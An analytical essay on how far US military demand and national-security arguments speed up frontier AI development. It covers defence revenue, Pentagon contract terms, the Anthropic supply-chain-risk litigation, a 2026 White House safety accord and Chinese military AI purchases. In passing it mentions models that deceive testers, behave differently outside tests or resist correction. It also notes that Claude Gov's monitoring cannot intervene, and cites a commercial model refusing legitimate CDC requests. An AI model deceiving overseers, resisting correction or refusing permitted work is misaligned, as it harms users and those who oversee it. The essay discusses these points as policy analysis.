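Some companies depend on military demand, and a fall in it would seriously damage Palantir or Anduril. The Brennan Center reports that in 2025 Palantir earned a record $903 million from defence and Anduril, a drone maker, earned a record $912 million. Defence made up a fifth of Palantir's total revenue of about $4.5 billion, and other government agencies added more. Yet the two companies' combined defence revenue for the year was less than what the four big technology companies spend on capital goods in an average day.

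Frontier AI companies depend little on military funding. In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion that year. Even the full $200 million, paid within twelve months, would have been about 1% of its revenue at that rate. The share would be far smaller for Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

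The 1% figure leaves out civilian agencies, foreign governments, later contracts for secret networks, and military customers who use a model through another company's product, as Maven's users do. Including these sales could raise it to several percent, which still would not make government a leading customer.

Defence work can attract AI companies even when the military is a small customer. Military contracts may last for years, and a company that has passed the Pentagon's security checks can more easily sell to banks or hospitals. Executives may also value influence in Washington far more than the revenue from a particular contract. But a company that wants defence work for these reasons might have trained its next model just as soon without it.

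The companies that depend most on the military also receive little of its money. Defence-technology start-ups get less than 1% of the value of Pentagon contracts, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military and would benefit from a larger budget. He reports that commands mostly pay for such software from the same operations accounts that cover training and maintenance, and that the Iran war drained those accounts. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency money, with no dedicated sum for AI software. The war thus increased the military's use of AI while reducing the money that many commands had to buy it.

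### Can a small share have a large effect?

Defence funding may have a larger effect on AI than its seven per cent share suggests. The best evidence is the history of DARPA, which has repeatedly paid for work before companies could see a market for it. Buck's work on graphics chips cost a tiny fraction of what companies now spend on those chips. In 2005 DARPA gave a $2 million prize to a Stanford team whose car drove itself across 132 miles of desert. The team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started Google's self-driving car project. Apple's assistant Siri also grew out of a DARPA programme.

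Research of this kind could still have effects far beyond its cost. DARPA might, for example, fund a new type of low-power chip that investors consider too risky. But this argument applies only to ideas that companies would otherwise neglect, and they aren't neglecting frontier models. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the leading laboratories now pay for speculative research themselves to try to get ahead of one another. Defence research probably still speeds up particular technologies that AI uses, and the benefit may take decades to appear, but it's much harder to argue that the current race among laboratories depends on it.

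Loans let the Pentagon influence more spending than its budget suggests. When a US agency lends money, its budget has to cover only the expected cost of the loan, such as losses from unpaid loans. The Pentagon's request includes $20 billion to cover such costs for its Office of Strategic Capital, which can draw on $200 billion in lending authority that Congress approved in 2025, ten times the budgeted amount.

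The $200 billion is unlikely to all go to AI data centres, though if it did, it would equal more than a quarter of the four companies' spending for 2026. The office is meant to strengthen the defence industry as a whole, including its supplies of critical materials. Large technology companies can also borrow from private lenders, so a Pentagon loan makes more difference to a mine or a specialised parts factory that banks consider too risky. Such a loan could speed up AI if that supplier were holding up the production of chips or electrical equipment, so the effect would depend on who received the loans. The $20 billion is also part of the stalled $350 billion package.

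Guaranteed purchases had a very large effect on an earlier technology, the integrated circuit. In 1962 the American government bought nearly all the circuits that the country's companies made, mostly for Minuteman missiles and the Apollo programme. That gave manufacturers a reason to expand and improve production. By 1968 the average price had fallen from about $50 to just over $2, and private customers were buying most of the output. The Pentagon still uses such guarantees. In 2025 it promised the rare-earth company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, because Chinese competition had made private investors wary.

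AI chipmakers, by contrast, already have more orders than they can fill. According to Fitzgerald, Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, 20 times the Pentagon's request for AI computing. These commitments also cover things like energy, but they are so large that a military guarantee would add little to a chipmaker's confidence. A guarantee could matter more for a product with few civilian buyers, such as a chip that can withstand radiation.

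Lastly, if investors stopped funding AI companies, the government might decide that the country could not do without them and rescue them. Technology companies are spending so heavily that some are running short of cash. Over the year to September, the four companies' free cash flow (what remains after operations and capital spending) was about $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost over $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending.

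In August 2025 the US government set a partial precedent for supporting AI companies when it took a stake of about 10% in the struggling chipmaker Intel, using money that included $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. But when an OpenAI executive raised the idea of federal support for AI financing that November, the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a bailout. He argued that if one of the country's several frontier companies failed, others would take its place.

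Sacks might have answered differently if all the companies had been failing at once. Even then, the Pentagon could not have sustained the industry's present level of spending. Its $48.9 billion request would cover about 24 days of what the four companies spend. That money could save one laboratory or keep some data centres working, which might be enough to preserve the country's ability to build frontier models, though at a much slower pace. DARPA's record is not encouraging either, since it cut AI funding in 1987, just as the commercial market was collapsing.

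If investors expect the government to rescue AI companies for national-security reasons, they may lend to them at lower interest rates even before any crisis, and defence budgets would not record that help. This is speculation so far. It would be better supported if lenders charged lower rates to AI companies with important defence work than to similar companies without it.

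## How do military contracts change what AI companies build and permit?

Military sales bring frontier AI companies too little money to pay for their models, but the military can still influence what the companies build and permit. In 2026 the Pentagon set conditions on how quickly companies should deliver new models and what uses they must allow the armed forces. When Anthropic refused one of those conditions, the government tried to cut it off from far more business than the Pentagon had ever given it.

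### What the January strategy rewards

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy consists mostly of orders to his own officials, which affect companies through contracts. The Department of War must treat his target of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release as "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A company whose models get through security approval quickly could therefore win a contract over one whose models are better but take months to install.

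The 30-day period begins when a company releases a model to the public, so the company still controls the timing. The rule does not reward a company for finishing a model sooner, and it sets no deadline for models withheld from the public, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The Pentagon has so far struggled to move that fast. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot portal, but Vincent reports that this took until the end of August. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it even for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

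Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on "deployment velocity" for seven flagship projects. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps them. The second criterion could reward reliability, if officials find a good way to measure how much a system helps. But a manager who postpones a launch to run another test will look slow in the next report, and no statistic will show any accident the test prevents.

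Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. Read literally, this could include the senior review of new autonomous weapons, because that review is required by a Pentagon directive rather than a law. The Senate committee's draft would write the review into law, so the board could not waive it.

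Hegseth's most contentious order gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the military use a product for any legal purpose, even if the maker's own policy forbids it. American law permits a wide range of military uses. Pentagon policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, for example, so a company that accepts the clause agrees to let its model help run one.

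Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, expects tension between these criteria and the safety limits companies normally put on their products. It suggests that some companies may need to make separate civilian and military versions. Some have already done so. Anthropic made Claude Gov for national-security customers, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil.

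### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth's remark that slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment" comes between orders to measure adoption rates and to report on speed. He is probably using "alignment" in its technical sense, and means that models will sometimes misbehave but the armed forces should use them anyway. Commanders accept a similar risk with most new equipment, and in a war it can be right to field something useful before it is perfect.

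But Hegseth may have been telling officials not to wait until every office agreed. Elsewhere in the strategy, he uses the word only for policies that match each other. His orders are "aligned with" the White House's AI plan, and he wants existing Pentagon guidance to align with his own.

Loss of control is the risk Hegseth is least likely to have had in mind. He mentions no model that deceives its testers or resists correction, and gives no sign of having considered that danger. His sentence is therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon knowingly accepted an existential risk, but better evidence about companies' incentives. Hegseth made speed and "objectivity", by which he means freedom from ideological tuning, primary criteria for buying models. He set no minimum standard for alignment, so a company that spends an extra two months on it gains nothing under his criteria and may lose its place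 to a faster rival.

### From the Google protest to the 2026 agreements

In 2018 the strongest pressure on Google came from its own staff. After learning about the company's work on Project Maven, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Around a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. He still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

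The protest worked because Google needed its engineers much more than it needed the contract. It had less effect on the Pentagon, which found other contractors and kept expanding Maven.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but still prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow some national-security work, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had agreed to help Anduril improve its defences against drones. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

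OpenAI and Google made these changes before Hegseth issued his strategy, so the "any lawful use" clause can't have caused them. The government market was growing, and the companies wanted a share of it. Their leaders may also have believed the argument about foreign rivals, and it is hard to tell how much each motive counted.

The agreements of 2026 went further. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026), the Pentagon said the companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology. That wording is close to Hegseth's clause, though individual contracts may contain other limits.

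Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI model allowed on the Pentagon's classified network until that year, but Anthropic was not on the list.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the agencies use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those exclusions when it signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, and gave the company a top-secret clearance while they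 were in force.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept its two exclusions, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he thought the law was out of date because AI "fundamentally changes what is possible". For example, agencies can buy some commercial data about people's movements without a warrant. Few analysts would have time to combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals, but an AI model could do it cheaply.

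Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The statement about weapons is narrower than it sounds, because under the Pentagon's rules a commander can be involved without approving individual targets.

If the Pentagon wanted neither use, it would have lost little by accepting the exclusions, and Anthropic would have lost little by trusting the law. Both refused because they disagreed about who should decide. Hegseth argued that the president and the officials he appoints direct the armed forces, and that no company should have a veto. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but argued that any supplier has the right to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. He repeatedly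 offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

Michael also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

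The distrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in the 3 January operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how Claude had been used.

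When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private production for national defence. The two threats conflict, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

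Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

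Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage, since they kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed working with it on Mythos. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that she left the Pentagon free to choose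 another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but he objected to a company taking the business and keeping control. However, Anthropic's terms were not secret, and the Pentagon had used Claude under them for many months.

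The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under a broader 2018 law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas the country was in an active military conflict.

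On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that motives didn't matter under this definition.

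Anthropic had shown that it could not alter Claude or switch it off once the model was running on military systems. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber". This is the government's best argument, and Hegseth's strategy makes it stronger, because a military that updates its models more often has to trust the developer's latest training more often.

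But the argument applies to every developer, including those the Pentagon hired instead. The Pentagon also tests each version of Claude before using it, and Lin noted that officials never explained why those tests would miss a hidden change.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that the next company would have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

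Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The judges did disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for what the company had said, while Katsas concluded that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials were angry about both the company's statements and its refusal.

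On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

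The Pentagon did not wait for the outcome of the dispute before moving away from Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move to other companies' models was nearly complete. One drawback was that parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

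### Better models, or fewer limits?

The Pentagon would probably have accepted Anthropic's two exclusions if its main concern had been getting the most capable models quickly. It already had Claude on its classified networks, and Hegseth admired the model. He gave Claude up, during a war in which American forces were using it, to establish that suppliers don't set limits. He could do so because other companies were willing to replace Anthropic, as they had been when Google left Maven. One company's refusal therefore seems to change who supplies the military, and perhaps to delay the supply by some months, but not to prevent the military from getting the technology.

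The dispute also shows that the Pentagon has more power over AI companies than its small share of their revenue suggests. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, although its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Hegseth's announcement could have done much greater damage, because Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors. A complete ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic might have left it unable to train new models.

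That would have slowed a leading AI developer, the opposite of what the causal claim predicts. The formal designations were much narrower than the announcement, and Lin ruled the wider ban illegal. But other executives saw what the government was willing to try and can't be sure a court would protect them in time.

Military contracts have less effect on what AI companies build than on what they permit. Ordinary commercial models refuse some requests that a government customer has good reason to make. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, had this problem with the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Companies make military versions, which refuse fewer requests, by adapting models they have already trained. This takes far less computing power than training a new model and does little to make the most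 advanced models more capable.

Military versions also give the developer less information. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the requests, and the monitoring can't intervene. This is reasonable for secret work, but it means that if a model behaves strangely on a classified network, the people best able to understand why may never hear about it.

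There is little evidence that contract terms have led any company to train a more capable model sooner. The companies were already racing to release models to civilian customers, and the 30-day rule applies only after such a release. The agreements might help a small company such as Reflection attract investors, which could add a competitor at the frontier. For the largest companies, the agreements mainly speed up deployment and reduce limits on use.

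Weaker limits could still matter for existential risk. If a developer found that its model sometimes deceived users, and retrained it in a way that also removed an ability the military relies on, the Pentagon might be able to call that a supply-chain risk under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, however good the developer's reasons. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that a government could try to make a company supply a model the company considers unsafe. No court has decided such a case, and Anthropic's two exclusions were not about extinction. But a company that expects to be punished for a modest limit will be more reluctant to adopt a more ambitious one.

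### Why commanders also want reliable systems

Soldiers have good reason to dislike unreliable weapons, since they may be the first to die when one fails. Delivering a system within 30 days doesn't help an officer if the drone attacks a friendly vehicle or the planning software shows a bridge that doesn't exist. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI".

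This interest in reliability helps to explain why the Pentagon tested ChatGPT for months despite Hegseth's impatience, and why its rules require realistic testing of autonomous weapons. The government also raised reliability in its case against Anthropic. Michael warned in his memo that models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and could contain hidden biases, and the judges pressed the same point at the hearing in May. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

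That concern, if taken seriously, would be a reason not to rely on any frontier model for critical work. It would also support Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous warfare, since Amodei objected to that use because Claude was not reliable enough. The Pentagon instead raised the concern only against Anthropic, then signed agreements with its competitors. Officials seem to have worried more about a developer interfering with a model than about a model failing on its own.

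The Pentagon has also assigned few people to responsible AI. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled just three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The working council for responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said this was because the division was busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI.

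Hegseth's strategy can't be the main cause of these gaps. The council stopped meeting under the Biden administration, more than a year before he issued the strategy, and the investigators counted the staff only weeks after its release. Responsible AI was evidently a low priority before "speed wins" became official policy. Units that buy and test their own systems may do careful work that a small central office would never record. But a staff of three can do little to resist a board whose purpose is to remove barriers.

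Commanders value reliability mainly where failures are frequent and easy to see. Exercises will expose a targeting program that confuses trucks with tanks, and the officers who use it will complain. They are much less likely to discover that a model behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere, or that it would resist correction if it had the chance. Michael apparently gives such dangers little weight. In September he dismissed a widely shared warning about AI from an Anthropic researcher (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A military could therefore demand very dependable software while doing almost nothing about loss of control.

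## Is there an AI race with China, and who says so?

A government can speed up AI without buying any of it, by choosing not to slow companies down. American politicians who defend that choice usually point to China. Defence money covers little of the cost of frontier AI, and military contracts have mostly changed which uses companies permit. National security may therefore affect AI development more as an argument against slowing down than through military spending. That argument can influence policy even if China is not racing.

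### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The boldest call for a race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress. In November 2024 it called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues quote it. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs under army control. The commission proposed a more commercial programme, with multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give their orders the military's highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill them first.

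The commission gave little evidence that China was trying to build AGI, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out within days. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That is plausible, but it would give the United States a reason to want AGI whatever China was doing. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which makes Maven.

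The recommendation had no legal force, and Congress did not take it up. Its nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and explicitly compared to the Manhattan Project. It gives scientists AI tools built on the Energy Department's data and supercomputers, and its stated goal is faster scientific discovery. Companies built the data centres the commission had wanted, mostly with private money. The proposal shows how much some official advisers were willing to propose, but it can't have sped up AI much.

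### China as a reason not to regulate

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later, he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI national policy and listed national security among the reasons. A government dropping a safety-reporting rule and citing security is the kind of evidence needed to show that national-security demand drives AI development regardless of existential risk.

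The repeal is weak evidence, though. Republicans had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, saying that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so they might have repealed it even without a foreign rival. Reporting a test also takes far less time than training a model, so dropping the requirement probably saved the companies very little time.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, made the connection much more openly. It said the country with the largest AI industry would gain economic and military benefits. The administration said it would "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. The plan also asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal money.

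The plan did address safety. It acknowledged that developers poorly understand how frontier models work internally, and it called for research on controlling them and for tests of their national-security risks. But it treated unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and it did not address the risk of extinction.

The China argument has done less well in Congress. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and his allies tried to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, partly on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Trump then ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court, but state legislatures have kept passing them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a Congress at an impasse. House Speaker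 Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier task force's proposals and that consensus was "elusive". Both are ordinary reasons for a legislature to do nothing, and neither depends on competition with China.

### The accord of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of other leading companies agreed. This was a harder test of the argument because companies rarely ask for this, and a government worried about the danger could have helped them coordinate.

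Trump instead invited company leaders to the White House, where on 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

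A company that carried this out honestly might catch a dangerous model earlier. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, and Duball reports no means of enforcing it. It also doesn't limit how fast companies may develop new models.

The signatories disagreed about what the agreement meant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for either view, since it mentions that laws might follow eventually. Amodei also used the language of a race, saying that everyone must work together to "win safely".

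This episode is the best evidence that the race argument speeds up AI. Business leaders asked for a slowdown, and Trump refused, citing the American lead over China as a reason. But it is hard to say how much faster AI is moving as a result. The companies could each have slowed down without his permission, and they didn't, presumably because they feared one another. Trump also opposes new AI regulation for other reasons, so he might have refused anyway.

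On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate (Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). In US government documents, the phrase can now refer to a chatbot that fills in travel forms, so an official who promises to win at "super intelligence" may have no plan to build superintelligence in the older sense.

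### What officials say about catastrophe

Trump's remarks that month clearly put him among those who consider the danger negligible. On 26 September he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He compared fears that AI will kill everyone to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign, both of which he calls hoaxes. He thought the people raising those fears wanted to "stop our progress".

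Trump does accept that people may misuse AI. After the meeting with company leaders, he said that frontier models would be "used for the good" and that when they weren't, "we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do this. They could catch a criminal who used a model to plan an attack, but they would be much less help with a model that was out of control. The accord does cover models that misbehave on their own, so either Trump's view is less fixed than it sounds or he was content to endorse language that mattered more to the companies than to him.

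Sacks has also played down the danger. In August 2025 he argued that predictions of one model suddenly leaping ahead of the rest had proved wrong, because the leading models were still close in ability. If he is right, the danger of losing control is probably smaller, but the advantage of being first is probably smaller too, because a country a few months behind would have time to catch up.

Johnson accepts some danger but thinks the competition with China outweighs it. He told reporters, according to ABC News, that he wanted industry leaders and officials to meet quickly and work out safety measures together, but that "we don't need everybody to panic right now". He seems to have had something like the accord in mind, since he presented safeguards and the American lead as compatible.

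Vice President JD Vance comes closest to the view that the danger may be real but stopping alone would be useless. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him that May whether the country could pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. In September 2026 he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

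Someone with Vance's worry should be very interested in an agreement that also binds China. The administration had a chance to explore one when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. According to the Chinese account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

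Trump showed little interest in going further. Just after the summit he said he "would rather not integrate", because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the same position in early October. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

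American policy therefore seems to rest more on Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead and safe than on Vance's fear that China would cheat. A country in the lead has more to lose from a joint slowdown. Xi's offers don't prove deep concern about AI, since the country that is behind would gain from a slowdown. He has also proposed talks rather than any specific limit on Chinese developers.

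None of these officials has said both that a catastrophe is likely and that the country must keep developing AI anyway. Their statements are therefore poor evidence for the robustness claim, which is about what governments would do if they believed in the danger. Vance at least considered the possibility, and said he didn't know.

### What the Chinese military is buying

China's armed forces want AI. Their strategists describe modernisation in three overlapping phases: acquiring machines, connecting them with information networks, and finally "intelligentization", in which AI helps forces sense, decide and strike faster than the enemy. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed armed four-legged robots it calls robotic wolves.

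The Chinese military's purchases are better evidence of its interest in AI than its parades are. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* draws on a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, or about four a day. State-owned companies and research institutes with military ties are central to this market, but many smaller firms without those ties also win contracts. The Chinese government encourages this through "military-civil fusion", a policy of bringing civilian technology and suppliers into defence.

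A count of notices doesn't measure spending, and the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to be public. An earlier study from the same centre, based on contracts from 2020, estimated that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The total has probably grown since, but it would have to be many times larger to compare with what American technology companies spend on data centres.

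Some of the purchases involve general-purpose models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks on its own. Like the Pentagon, the Chinese military is mostly adapting models that companies built for civilians.

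Chinese officers also have doubts about the technology. The Georgetown centre reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on military AI in 2024 and found experts worrying about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. American officers had much the same complaints, and some of the Chinese experts thought the United States was well ahead.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute sees the contest with China as more about adopting AI than about the technology itself. It considers China dangerous because the Chinese government can push a commercial technique into many military units. It wants the Pentagon to respond by spreading AI through US forces faster, and neither country needs to build AGI for this kind of adoption.

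### Does China want superintelligence?

In 2017 the Chinese government said it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since then, it has focused most on getting people to use AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in areas from manufacturing to public services. A country could meet those targets with cheap models some way behind the frontier.

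Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI or superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was now certain but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was self-improving superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as his company's aim. These statements are much like those of American executives, and they make it hard to argue that nobody in China is interested in AGI.

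But a company's ambition is different from a national programme, and Wu was also selling cloud services. At the time, Alibaba planned to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four biggest American spenders plan to invest an average of about ten times as much each in 2026, though Alibaba may well have raised its budget since.

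A shortage of chips explains at least part of it. American export controls have restricted China's access to the best AI chips since October 2022, and Chinese manufacturers can't yet make enough chips of the same quality. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

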